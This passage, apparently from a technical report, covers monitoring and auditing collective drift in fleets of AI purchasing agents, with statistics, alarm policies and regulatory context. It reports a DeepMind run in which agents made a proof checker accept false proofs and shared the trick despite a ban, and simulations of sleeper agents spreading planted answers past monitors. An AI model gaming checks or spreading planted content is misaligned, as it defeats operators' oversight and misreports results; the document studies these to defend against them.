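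The index is the weighted sum of the four group averages over a rolling window of 50 interactions. It signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. Waiting for several windows is sensible, since collective drift has to last, but the paper doesn't justify the 0.75 threshold or give its false alarm rate. The paper also uses 0.85 as the threshold for detectable drift and 0.70 to select drifted systems for comparison.

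The weights determine which changes can push the index below the alarm threshold. The rate of human intervention, which Rath calls "the ultimate drift indicator", has a weight of 0.20/3, or about 0.07. If people had to correct every interaction and the other 11 measures stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93. It drops below 0.75 only if at least three measures collapse completely, or more of them partially.

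The three-window rule is also hard to reconcile with the data. Half of the simulated workflows had at most 127 interactions, which is enough for only two separate windows of 50, so these workflows could never trigger the alarm unless the windows overlap. Overlapping windows share data, which makes three low values in a row weaker evidence than they appear.

The evidence comes from 847 simulated workflows, in which 87.3% of tasks succeeded when the index was above 0.85 and 50.6% when it was below 0.70. These results can't validate the index for real fleets, because the simulation's parameters determined both the drift and the correct outcomes. The limitations section describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services, but the methods describe only simulated ones. The paper also calls behavioural boundaries the fastest group to degrade and response consistency the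 most resilient, though their declines were nearly equal, at 46% and 45%. Rath promised to release the code on publication and the simulation data on request. The 0.75 threshold remains an uncalibrated proposal until others have tested the index on working agents.

The index's most serious problem for detecting collective drift is that it counts agreement as healthy. One of its measures is the share of group decisions in which all or most agents agree, and a higher share raises the index. If the purchasing agents voted each week on a preferred supplier, and their votes moved from an even split to 80 votes for supplier A, the index could rise by up to 0.08. Monoculture collapse, in which similar agents all make the same mistake, could also raise it. An operator who wants to monitor agreement should chart it separately and investigate both unusually high and unusually low values.

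The index also measures similarity to the first 20 interactions, so an agent that starts badly and improves will lose points for several of its improvements.

### When to reset the limits

Alarm limits are set for a particular fleet doing particular work. After a known change to either, the old limits may cause constant false alarms or miss real problems.

- **Group size:** A share of 25 orders varies more than a share of 100. If the fleet shrinks from 100 agents to 25, the standard deviation of A's share rises from 5 points to about 8.5, and limits of 5% and 35% would raise a false alarm in about 8% of weeks. In a fleet of 400, the same limits would be more than four standard deviations from the mean and would miss moderate shifts. A new group size can also change which option the agents settle on.
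- **Model version:** The baseline describes agents on the old model, and an update can change their preferences at once, as it did in the mock shop.
- **Task mix:** A change in the work can move A's share by itself, as the paper orders did. The company can avoid many of these resets by keeping a separate chart for each type of task.

Resetting the baseline shouldn't hide the effect of the change that prompted the reset. If the company discards the old baseline with every model update, it accepts the new model's behaviour without checking it. Before the update, staff should send the same probe queries to agents on the old and new versions and record the difference. Someone has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable before it becomes the baseline.

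NIST advises against changing control limits frequently, because the purpose of a control chart is to compare the present with the past. It gives three good reasons to set new limits: at least 30 more values have been collected with no known change in the process, the process has changed in a major way, or a known event has altered how it works. A moving baseline goes against this advice by changing the limits at every check, which is another reason not to use one alone.

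For the first weeks after a reset, the baseline is short, so the usual limits are too narrow. With ten values, the company would need limits about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean to keep the false alarm rate at 0.27%. It can start with these limits and narrow them as data accumulate.

### A threshold policy for the purchasing fleet

Suppose the fleet has run for 30 weeks, with each supplier's weekly share of orders averaging about 20% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Every Monday, the company calculates each supplier's share of the previous week's routine orders, counting only orders for which all five suppliers had stock. It compares each share with two baselines. The frozen reference is those first 30 weeks, stored with the fleet's size, model version and task mix at the time. The moving baseline is the latest 30 weeks.

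| Level | Trigger for any supplier | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | More than 2 standard deviations above the mean of either baseline (30% on the frozen reference) | An analyst checks prices and recent updates, then sends probe queries, within two working days |
| Action | More than 3 standard deviations above either mean (35% on the frozen reference), or two warnings in a row | The named decision-maker accepts, limits or reverses the change within a week |
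| Policy limit | An average above 40% over four weeks | The decision-maker redistributes orders or asks senior management for an exception |

SAP's *Warning Limits*, part of a business-software manual, advises taking another sample when a value lies between the two levels. The company follows this advice after a warning and doesn't change any agents at this stage.

If nothing changes, the frozen reference will produce about seven or eight warnings a year across the five suppliers and, on average, slightly less than one value above the action level. These figures allow for the short baseline but assume normally distributed data and independent weeks. The moving baseline and the rule about two warnings will add some more. If staff can't handle that many, the company should raise the warning level before monitoring begins.

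The two baselines together reveal more than either does alone. If only the moving baseline raises an alarm, something has changed recently, even if the new share would have been normal in the first months. For example, A's share might jump to 28% after half a year at 10%. If only the frozen reference raises an alarm, the fleet has moved away from its original behaviour and stayed there. If both raise an alarm, the share is high compared with both the first months and the recent past, and the change is probably recent.

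In the original example, A's share rose from 20% to 80% in six months. If the rise was steady, the share would have passed 30% in the fifth week and 35% in the seventh. At that point, the decision-maker would have had to deal with 35 departments instead of 80. If the analyst found that the search tool had begun to sort suppliers alphabetically, the company could fix the tool and leave the affected weeks out of the moving baseline. If A had cut its prices, the decision-maker might let the share rise to the policy limit.

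The policy has to name an individual decision-maker and a deputy, not just a team. In this company the decision-maker could be the head of purchasing, who has the authority to pause agents and to accept the risk of depending on A. OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the news didn't reach the leaders responsible for incident response.

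After the head of purchasing accepts a change, the frozen reference would keep triggering the same alarm. If A settles at 38%, the company can add a second frozen reference at that level, with a written reason and a review date three months away. It should also keep the original on the chart, so that anyone asked to accept another small change can see how far the fleet has moved in total.

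## Reproducing a failure and finding its cause

In the seventh week, supplier A's share of the purchasing fleet's routine orders reaches 36%, just above the action limit. The alarm means this share is unusual for the fleet, but it doesn't identify the cause. Once staff have saved copies of the shared resources, they can work through the possible causes, starting with those that are easiest to rule out.

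### Five checks in order

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement fault | Agents' logs and another system's record, such as invoices | The two records disagree |
| Change of task mix | A's share within each type of order, before and after | The shares within types haven't moved |
| Model or prompt update | Agents on the old and new versions in the same week | Only agents on the new version changed |
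| Outside event | The fleet, buyers outside it, and agents that never read other agents' output | All of them changed |
| Spread from agent to agent | Agents that read a changed agent's output and agents that didn't; copies of the fleet with and without links | Readers switch more often, after reading, and the copy without links doesn't drift |

The apparent drift may be a measurement fault. If A's website is slow, agents may retry their orders, and the log may count every attempt. Comparing the log with invoices would reveal this within an hour. For a text metric, the equivalent check is to recompute the baseline and the latest value with the same code and embedding model.

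A's share can rise just because the mix of tasks has changed, as it did with the paper orders. To check for this, staff can recalculate the latest share using the baseline's mix of orders. If the result is close to 20%, the agents' preferences probably haven't changed.

**Update.** It is easy to check whether an update caused the failure if the company introduces updates gradually, with a random half of the agents switching a week later than the rest. Even then, the update can indirectly affect the late half, since agents on the old version may read notes by agents on the new one. The cleanest comparison uses fresh copies of both versions with the same saved memory. If every agent switched on the same day, that is the only comparison left. A provider can also change a hosted model without changing its name, so an update may have happened even if the company's records don't show one.

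If an outside event caused the shift, such as A cutting its prices, the company's human buyers should also have moved towards A, as should the few agents that never read other agents' output. Those isolated agents would respond to a model update too, so staff should rule out an update first. Questions with permanent answers offer another comparison. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, for example, any change in how agents answered the 40 permanent questions would have had to come from inside the population.

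**Spread** comes last because the other causes can look like it. Testing for it means comparing the agents that switched with those that didn't. Suppose 14 of the 16 agents that just switched to A had recently read a note by an agent already using A, but so had 67 of the 84 that didn't switch. The rates are 88% and 80%, so reading the notes may have made no difference. Timing also helps distinguish spread from the other causes. An update or a price cut reaches many agents at once, whereas a copied choice has to follow the links between agents, and each agent can switch only after reading something another agent wrote.

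Agents can also change together without copying one another. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a Cooperative AI Foundation blog post, Anderson warns that misalignment arising from an agent's context might be correlated across instances. If all the agents run on one model and face the same impossible deadline, many may take the same shortcut independently. A log of messages between the agents can't rule this out, because the messages may have been about other things.

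#### An isolated copy of the fleet

The most convincing test of spread is an experiment on a copy of the fleet. The copy needs the same instructions, saved memories, stream of orders, tools and links between agents (who can read whom) as the live fleet. It should buy from simulated suppliers and have no access to the live fleet's memory. Staff run some copies with the links intact and others with the links cut.

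More than one cause may be at work, so it's worth varying two at a time. Suppose the search tool has started to sort suppliers alphabetically, and repeated runs give these average shares for A:

| | No shared memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original order of suppliers | 20% | 22% |
| Alphabetical order | 30% | 70% |

The sorted list adds 10 points by itself and the shared memory adds 2, but together they add 50. Staff who stopped at the third check would blame only the list, while those who looked only at messages would blame the memory. Removing either one would prevent most of the drift.

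The copies should start from a state saved before the drift began. A group that has already drifted may stay that way after the cause is gone, like the simulated agents that kept a new opinion after the agents that had introduced it left. If staff fix the search tool in the live fleet and A's share stays high, the tool may still have caused the drift.

### Why replaying one agent's log seldom works

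Suppose the legal department's agent was the first to switch, and staff replay its recorded inputs. This is a reasonable way to study that agent, but it can't show what the fleet would have done if the agent had chosen differently, because the other agents' messages are fixed in the recording. If the agent picks B in the replay, the recorded replies still respond to its original choice of A.

Replaying the whole fleet solves that problem, but the replay is unlikely to match the original run exactly. Even if each agent repeats its recorded choice 99% of the time, all 100 agents do so in a given week only 37% of the time, and the chance that they do so for seven weeks in a row is about one in 1,100. Staff therefore have to try to reproduce the same kind of outcome rather than the same sequence of events.

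A collective failure may also depend on an early event. Staff can look for that event by starting copies from several saved states. If four of ten copies started from the first week drift to A, but all ten started from the third week do, something between those weeks probably made the drift much more likely. Staff can then search two weeks of records instead of seven.

The records needed to reproduce a failure may no longer exist. Agents overwrite notes, suppliers change their websites, and engineers repair faulty systems, as when OpenAI replaced the repository that held its agents' first message board. The provider may also have retired the model version, and a company can keep its own copy only if the model is open-weight. If the drift reappears on the current version, the company still has a problem to fix. If it doesn't, the old version may have been part of the cause, but staff can no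 longer test that directly.

### How much identical runs differ

At a temperature of 0, a model should always pick the most likely next word, so identical prompts should produce identical answers, but they often don't. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran the same prompts 20 or 30 times each on GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model. At a temperature of 0, the number of distinct answers averaged 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama, which is about seven distinct answers in 30 runs for GPT-4o mini and three for Llama. At 0.7, almost every answer was different for both models.

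Replays that change the prompt slightly will probably vary more. When Nicholson reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, the figures at a temperature of 0 rose to 57% and 27%. The study was small, covered two older models and counted any difference in wording, so many of the differences may be harmless.

In a much larger experiment, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured whether such differences affect the agents' success. Agents attempted 500 programming tasks ten times in each of 12 set-ups, or 60,000 attempts in total. Within a set-up, the best and worst of the ten overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Lowering the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores steadier. The paper points to rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and to how servers group requests, neither of which a customer of a hosted model can control.

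An overall score averages 500 tasks, which hides most of the variation. One agent, running on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. In sets of five identical attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on about 37% of tasks. For a stronger model, Devstral 2, results were mixed on 27%.

Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and these small differences grew into different ways of solving the task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports a similar pattern. Results varied least on simple tasks in one application and most on complex tasks across several applications, where an agent has more early decisions to make. A purchasing agent that searches a catalogue, checks a budget and emails a supplier is closer to the complex tasks.

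These experiments all tested agents working alone. In a fleet, one agent's output becomes another's input, so variation could spread. But a group can also be more predictable than its members, as large groups were in the naming game. The company therefore can't use single-agent measurements to determine how many runs of a fleet it needs.

### How many runs it takes

If a failure occurs in a fraction q of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company needs

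$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* provides probabilities for this formula from simulations in which groups of GPT-4o agents chose between the words White and African. Suppose the failure staff want to reproduce is a group settling on White.

| Number of agents | Runs that end on White | Runs needed to see it once |
|---|---|---|
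| 3 | 40.1% | 6 |
| 10 | 28.0% | 10 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 157 |
| 1,000 | At most 0.5% | At least 598 |

A team that saw this failure in a fleet of 100 and rebuilt the fleet with three agents would reproduce it within a few runs, but would overestimate how common it is by a factor of 21. If the failure were settling on African instead, the team would underestimate it, seeing it in 60% of runs instead of 98%. A small replica can also miss a failure entirely if the failure needs a minimum number of agents, like the reversal that Llama groups showed only with six or more.

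Runs without a failure are weaker evidence than they seem. A failure that never appears in n runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Twenty clean runs, for example, rule out only rates above 14%.

#### Testing a suspected cause

To show that a suspected cause produced the failure, staff have to compare runs with and without it. The number of runs they need depends on how much difference it makes. The table gives the runs required for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The figures come from a standard approximation, and exact tests on small samples need a few more runs.

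| Failure rate with the suspected cause | Failure rate without it | Runs of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10 |
| 50% | 20% | 39 |
| 10% | 2% | 138 |
| 50% | 40% | 388 |

The simulated towns of ten agents illustrate the problem. Suppose being in a mixed town raised an agent's chance of breaking a rule from 20% to 50%. A fair test of that effect would need 39 towns of each kind, but the published figures come from one of each.

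Staff need fewer runs if they compare a number instead of a yes-or-no outcome. If A's final share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, about 11 runs of each kind are enough to detect a difference of 10 points. This works less well if runs end at one extreme or the other, since the standard deviation is then much larger.

Pairing the runs can also help, because it removes some of the random variation from the comparison. Helm and colleagues studied sleeper agents, which behave normally at first and later start giving a planted answer. They ran each set-up 30 times with sleepers and 30 times without, using matched seeds (the starting values for a simulation's random numbers). A company that uses a hosted model can match the order of tasks and the meetings between agents, but usually not the model's own randomness.

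Even 60 runs can be too few for a rare outcome. In several of these set-ups, the monitor raised one to four alarms in 4,800 checks with sleepers, and zero or one in the same number of checks without them. None of those differences was significant.

### What a smaller replica has to preserve

The same simulations suggest that a small replica can work if it keeps the same ratio of sleepers to agents. Helm and colleagues gave the agents 500 questions and an average of nine contacts each. With ten sleepers, the planted answer ended up in the memory of all the other agents in a population of 100, but only 62% of them in a population of 1,000, 10% in one of 10,000 and 1% in one of 100,000. However, multiplying both the population and the number of sleepers by ten, with the same average number of contacts, changed the result by at most one percentage point.

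The range of subjects also affected the spread. With 50 questions instead of 500, a single sleeper reached every other agent at every population size tested, up to 100,000. A replica in which agents discuss only a few products could therefore greatly exaggerate how far a bad note about one product would spread.

Matching proportions wasn't enough in the naming game, where every agent was identical and changing only the number of agents changed the outcome. One difference is that a single planted answer can pass from agent to agent, whereas a naming convention depends on which word gains an early lead in the whole group. Staff usually won't know in advance which kind of failure they have, so they can run the replica at two or three sizes. If the failure rate changes with size, the smallest replica can't stand in for the fleet.

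### Cheaper substitutes for live agents

Calling a language model for every decision becomes expensive over 157 runs of 100 agents each. Two of the studies used a cheaper substitute for the model.

#### A table of choice probabilities

The table behind the naming-game simulations needs one entry for each possible memory. With two words to choose from, a meeting can leave four combinations of an agent's own word and its partner's. An agent remembers at most five meetings, so the number of entries is

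$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1{,}024 = 1{,}365.$$

For each memory, Flint and colleagues gave the model the corresponding prompt and read off its probabilities for the two words at the point where the answer begins. They rescaled these to add up to 1 and stored them.

A live round with 1,000 agents takes 2,000 model calls, which is about as much work as filling the whole table. Once the table is filled, further runs need no model calls. The researchers could therefore run most set-ups 1,000 times, and they used 100,000 runs to measure the distributions of how long groups took to agree.

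To validate the table, they compared 64 of its entries for Phi-4 with 1,000 live answers each, and the few that differed significantly still favoured the same word. Their comparison of whole groups is weaker evidence. In the preprint, it covers only three combinations of model and word pair, none of them with GPT-4o, the source of the probabilities used above. With 20 live runs per group size, as for Llama, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points, so the comparison would detect only large errors.

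The table leaves out everything that isn't in those 1,365 memories, such as prices, tools and the reasons agents give one another. It also grows quickly with the number of options. If agents choose among five suppliers instead of two words, each meeting has 25 combinations, and five meetings give about 10 million possible memories. If the provider doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, staff have to estimate every entry from repeated answers.

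The company could use a much coarser table. It might record only how many of the last five colleagues an agent heard from had bought from A, and whether A is currently the cheapest. That gives 12 situations, and asking an agent 200 times in each takes 2,400 calls. But this assumes that the order of events doesn't matter, and it sometimes did in the naming game.

#### A simple rule

Helm and colleagues replaced the language model with a short set of rules. If an honest agent finds the answer to a question in its memory, it repeats it, and otherwise it says that it doesn't know. If it finds the sleeper's planted phrase, it passes the phrase on 80% of the time, because the GPT-4o mini agents had done so at about that rate. The rules made it practical to run each of three scenarios 100 times, and later to simulate populations of up to 100,000 agents.

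The rules are less well validated than the table. The researchers plotted a live-agent simulation beside a rule-based one and found that the populations moved in qualitatively similar ways and had nearly identical accuracy. They used the rules to study alarm rates but didn't report testing whether the two versions raise alarms equally often. They checked the faster program for very large populations only against the original rule-based simulator, not against live agents.

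The rules worked well partly because the live agents had a simple job, which was to return the stored answer or say "I don't know". An agent that negotiates with suppliers has many more options. The 80% figure also applies to only one model and one planted phrase, and the rules leave out agents that grow suspicious, rephrase a claim or warn others. A rule-based simulation can show how far a known behaviour would spread but can't reveal one that nobody wrote into the rules.

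A sensible compromise for the purchasing fleet is to use the simulation to find which group sizes and conditions matter, then run live agents in a few of them. Staff should choose those few before seeing the live results and include at least one in which the simulation predicts no drift.

### A hundred agents proving theorems

A Google DeepMind experiment shows how quickly agents can spread a failure and report it. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on 71 mathematical problems. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. The system automatically added every proof that passed an automated checker to this library. The agents' instructions prohibited cheating. Each problem closed permanently once the checker accepted a proof, so the agents were racing one another.

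According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the run began at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. One agent then found a way to get the checker to accept false proofs. By 12:43, the checker had accepted proofs for all 34 remaining problems.

| Response | Agents |
|---|---|
| Used the method readily | 9 |
| Used it after refusing at first | 5 |
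| Objected or reported it | 24 |
| Never noticed | 62 |

Some of the 24 warned other agents, filed bug reports, suggested fixes or stopped working in protest. Nobody had instructed them to. But no one read the reports during the run, and the agents could not remove a false proof or reopen a problem.

A monitor that relied on the checker would have recorded a complete success. The pace might have raised suspicion, because the agents went from one accepted proof every 92 seconds to one about every 49 seconds, even though the remaining problems were probably harder than average. Independently checking a few of the accepted proofs would have shown whether they were valid.

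The evidence that the method spread between agents is fairly good. Agents found the false proofs in the library, wrote the method into their own notes and passed it on in private messages. The 62 agents that never noticed the false proofs are a rough comparison group, since they ran on the same model under the same rules and didn't find the method themselves. But they had less than half an hour to do so, and the race put all the agents under pressure, which could have pushed many towards cheating once they knew how. Runs with the library closed, and others in which problems stayed open after the first proof, would help separate the effect of sharing the method from the effect of the race, but neither press account mentions such runs.

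#### What one run can establish

A single run is enough to prove that agents can pass on a way of cheating despite an explicit ban, and that other agents may report it without being asked. The logs can also show how the method spread in that run.

A single run is weak evidence of how often this happens. If a failure appears in the only run, its true rate could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. Even that limit assumes that the researchers would have published the run whatever the outcome, and they may well have written it up because of what happened. According to The Next Web, the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke much less likely, but the article doesn't give the number of runs. Failures in three out of three runs would put the rate above about 37% at the same confidence, and ten out of ten would put it above 74%.

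The counts of agents have the same limitation. The 24 agents that objected could read one another's warnings, so one early message may have prompted several of the later ones, and another run might have two objectors or 60. The usual formula gives a range of about 16% to 33% for the underlying rate, but that range is valid only if the agents decided independently. At least one agent guessed that the problems were a test of whether it would cheat, and agents that don't suspect a test may behave differently.

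## Auditing a monitoring system and the population it watches

The automated checker in the DeepMind experiment accepted false proofs, so its records showed only successes. An operator's monitoring can also fail without the failure appearing in its records, so someone who didn't build it has to test it. That person also has to test the agents, because a monitor that works on the current agents may not work on later ones.

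### An audit in four steps

A seeded change is a harmless change that an auditor makes to test whether the monitor detects it. Seeded changes are the core of the audit, but the other steps determine whether the result is meaningful.

| Step | Evidence to request | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fix metrics and pass criteria | A document, dated before any test, with each metric, its baseline, its limits and the result that counts as a pass | A tour of the dashboards; limits with no recorded reason |
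| Test several group sizes and model mixes | The outcome of every run, including abandoned ones, with the number of agents and the exact model versions | One run with ten agents; the model developer's own test results |
| Seed harmless changes | A list of changes, sealed before the test, and an automatic export of all alarms from the same period | A demonstration of one obvious fault on a day the staff knew about |
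| Check past alarms | Every alarm from the past year, with who investigated it, what they changed and how they retested it | "We had no alarms"; a list of alarms that staff closed within minutes as false |

The operator has to set the criteria before the test because a fleet has many possible metrics, and one of them will often look good afterward. Suppose an operator tries five metrics on the same 20 seeded changes, and each metric has a 70% chance of detecting any given change. A metric named in advance has a 3.5% chance of detecting 18 or more. If the metrics succeed and fail independently, the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 16%.

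The auditor should also ask which collective failure would harm the operator most, and which metric would detect it. If the purchasing company worries most about a flood at supplier A's warehouse but tracks only how similar its agents' emails are, the auditor can fail the monitoring system without running a test.

For the second step, the company could run copies of the fleet with 30, 100 and 300 agents, since groups of different sizes can settle on different options. It could try three mixes at each size: all agents on the current model, all on the next version, and half on each. Running each of the nine combinations 20 times takes 180 runs. The company could reduce this to 100 runs by varying the size only with the current model and the mix only with 100 agents, but it would then miss a failure that appears only when 300 agents run on the next version.

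The pass criterion might be that, when all quotes are equal, a supplier ends up with more than 40% of orders in at most one of 20 runs. Even then, the true rate of such runs for that combination could be as high as 25%, so an operator that wants more certainty needs more runs.

### Seeding changes

Altering copied records tests only the metrics and their limits. Changing a test fleet also tests the logging, and changing the live fleet tests whether anyone reads the alarms. In the purchasing fleet, the auditor could move supplier B to the top of the search results, add a marked note praising supplier C to the shared memory, or switch a third of the agents to a newer model. On the live fleet, the auditor should restrict the changes to orders with equal quotes, so the company loses nothing. One person at the company should know the schedule and be able to stop the test. Staff have to restore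 the saved memories afterwards, because reversing a change doesn't always undo the drift it caused.

A seeded change counts only if it changes the agents' joint behaviour. If they ignore the note about C, there is no drift to detect, and the monitor shouldn't lose a point for not raising an alert. The auditor can set a minimum change in behaviour in advance, such as ten percentage points, and use invoices to check whether the agents reached it.

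The auditor also needs test periods with no seeded change, because a monitor that raises alarms constantly will raise one during every seeded change. Under the purchasing company's alarm policy, the frozen reference produces seven or eight false warnings a year across the five suppliers. If warnings come independently, a ten-week test would contain at least one false warning about three times in four. An alarm above the action level for the right supplier would occur by chance in about 3% of ten-week periods, so it is a much better definition of detection than any warning at all.

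Twenty such tests would take almost four years if run one after another, so most have to run in parallel on copies of the fleet, with perhaps one or two a year on the live fleet.

#### If the monitor detects 18 of 20

The estimated detection rate is 90%, and the exact 95% confidence interval (the Clopper-Pearson interval) runs from 68.3% to 98.8%. The lower end is the detection rate p at which 18 or more detections would happen only 2.5% of the time:

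$$\sum_{k=18}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{20-k} = 0.025.$$

The upper end of the interval is the detection rate at which 18 or fewer detections would happen 2.5% of the time. A monitor that misses nearly a third of changes could produce this result. With 180 detections out of 200, the interval would be about 85% to 94%.

Suppose that, to pass, the confidence interval's lower end had to be at least 70%. The monitor narrowly fails. It would pass with a one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% risk at the lower end and comes to 71.7%. Both methods are legitimate, so the document from the first step has to specify which one to use.

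The interval covers only chance variation among changes like the 20 in the test. Suppose ten were sudden, ten were gradual, and both misses were gradual. The detection rate for gradual changes is then eight out of ten, with an interval from 44% to 97%. The overall 90% depends on the even split the auditor chose, and a test with only sudden changes might have given 100%.

The interval also doesn't cover changes nobody thought to seed, agents that hide what they are doing, or a fleet that has since grown or moved to a new model. If all 20 copies started from the same saved state, they share whatever was unusual about that state, and the interval is too narrow. Staff who know an audit is under way may respond faster than usual.

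The auditor should also count the misses when reporting detection speed. If the 18 detections took three weeks on average and each test ended after ten weeks, the average for all 20 changes is at least 3.7 weeks. The median is easier to report because it doesn't depend on how long the two misses would have taken. The auditor should separately time the response, from the alarm to the decision, since a fast alarm is of little use if nobody acts on it.

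### Reading the alarm history

A year without alarms should concern the auditor. If the company should expect seven or eight false alarms a year, the chance of having none is less than one in 1,000, assuming they occur independently. Slow fluctuations would make the alarms cluster and raise that chance, but it's more likely that the monitor wasn't running or that someone widened the limits. The auditor should compare the dates of any changes to the limits with the dates of the alarms.

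For each real alarm, the auditor should ask for evidence that the remedy worked. *Agent Security RFI* warns that even after retraining, it is hard to confirm that a vulnerability is gone or that the fix works in other contexts. The operator should therefore have repeated the original trigger after the fix and tried a few variations. For example, if it corrected a problem with the order of the supplier list, it should also have tested the list sorted by the date each supplier joined.

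The auditor can also work backwards from known problems, taking the year's worst stock shortages and overpayments from the accounts and looking for alarms in the preceding weeks. Dismissed alarms are worth reviewing just as closely. A review of only confirmed incidents would have skipped the June alert that led OpenAI's responders to the agents' message board.

### What no single company can see

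An operator can pass this audit and still belong to a population that nobody monitors. Suppose ten companies of equal size choose among the same ten suppliers. Each sends 40% of its orders to a favourite and divides the rest equally among the others. If every company has a different favourite, each supplier gets 10% of all orders. If all ten favour the same supplier, it gets 40%, and a flood at its warehouse disrupts all ten companies in the same week. Each company's concentration index is identical in the two cases, so no company can tell from its own records which case it is in.

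A model provider handles calls from many customers, but it may not know which calls come from purchasing agents or what those agents bought. It also can't see customers that run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Responsibility can be divided even within a single product. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, notes that different people may govern each part of the coding agent Claude Code: Anthropic's model, an application layer for developers and settings that the user controls. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, expect agents to meet both copies of themselves and agents that other companies built to serve other interests, so one provider's view of the population will always be partial.

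Companies could share indicators with one another. In the example, exchanging concentration indices would not help, because all ten are the same. The companies would have to reveal how much they buy from each supplier, which they want to keep from rivals. Sharing can also weaken competition, as happened in the simulations by Bichler and colleagues when a rival's prices were visible. An independent body could collect the figures and publish only totals after a delay, but they would then come too late to help with fast failures.

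Companies could instead report to a supervisor, which can combine their figures without showing them to competitors. Reporting takes staff time on both sides and puts sensitive data in one place. A supervisor also usually covers only one sector, while the same model may serve banks, hospitals and shops.

A platform, such as a model provider or an online marketplace, could take measurements continuously. But it would have to analyse its customers' business, and a platform that sells its own purchasing agents could use what it learned to compete with them. Platforms also have little reason to announce that too many companies depend on them. A supervisor could reduce these problems by requesting specific counts, such as the number of customers on each model version, and checking how the platform produced them. Periodic reports to a supervisor seem the better choice for slow changes in dependence,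 but only a platform is likely to have the data in time when the change is sudden.

### The precedent in finance

Financial authorities have tried to measure dependence on common AI providers. The Financial Stability Board coordinates national authorities but can't bind them. For *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), it surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. The report proposes indicators such as the number of critical services that depend on one AI provider, the time and cost of switching, and the number of institutions that use each widely used model. An auditor can ask a single operator for the same information about its fleet.

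In UK surveys cited by the FSB, the three most-named model providers accounted for 44% of the providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. This measure counts mentions, so a model that corrects spelling can count as much as one that approves loans. Firms also classify models inconsistently, with some calling an outside model they have modified "third-party" and others calling it "internally developed".

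Correlated behaviour is harder to measure. The FSB says that direct indicators, such as a measure of interactions between AI models, aren't available, and suggests as a proxy the number of institutions that use each model. This number can overstate correlation, because two banks can use the same model with different data and act differently. It can also understate it, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found.

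Market data may sometimes help auditors without exposing any firm's records. The FSB cites a working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage affects many users at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the market, so it works as a rough natural experiment. This can show that traders rely on ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT makes them trade alike.

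Infrequent data collection is another weakness. Fewer than half of the responding authorities collected data every year, and none collected it more often. The purchasing fleet's move to supplier A took six months, so an annual survey could miss the whole rise. Many surveys are also voluntary, and the firms that answer may differ from those that don't. The FSB's members suggested asking a few simple questions, and one authority credited that approach for a very high response rate.

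The FSB's later work has concentrated on how each institution manages its own AI. Its June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, acknowledges that common models can cause correlated behaviour and that agents may interact in unanticipated ways even without colluding. But its 12 practices are voluntary options for individual institutions. In an August letter, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, called for resilience among critical outside providers, mainly because of cyber risk (FSB, 2026).

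The final version appeared on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear triggers that require an agent to seek approval. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the document's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. An approval trigger can stop a dangerous order, but it wouldn't help when 80 ordinary orders all go to A.

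### What current rules require

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act mainly regulates AI systems, and that an agent counts as a system. The Act also regulates general-purpose models, on which most agents run. An essay in Social Europe argues that the Act regulates the most advanced models mainly by evaluating them individually, much as regulators once examined banks one by one instead of the financial system. This criticism would be wrong about the Act as a whole, but it fits the rules for general-purpose models better.

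The Act does require some monitoring. According to CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release, keep logs and report serious incidents, and companies that deploy those systems must monitor their use and report incidents. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Agents that buy office supplies would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

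None of the duties that CERRE describes requires an operator to compare its agents with one another or with another company's. CERRE also points out that, under the Act, providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no comparable monitoring duties after release, and that these providers and the companies building on their models don't have to share information with each other about serious incidents. An outsider might be the only one to notice a failure that spans several firms, but the draft guidelines on incident reporting give users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report, according to *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents*, from Tech Policy Press.

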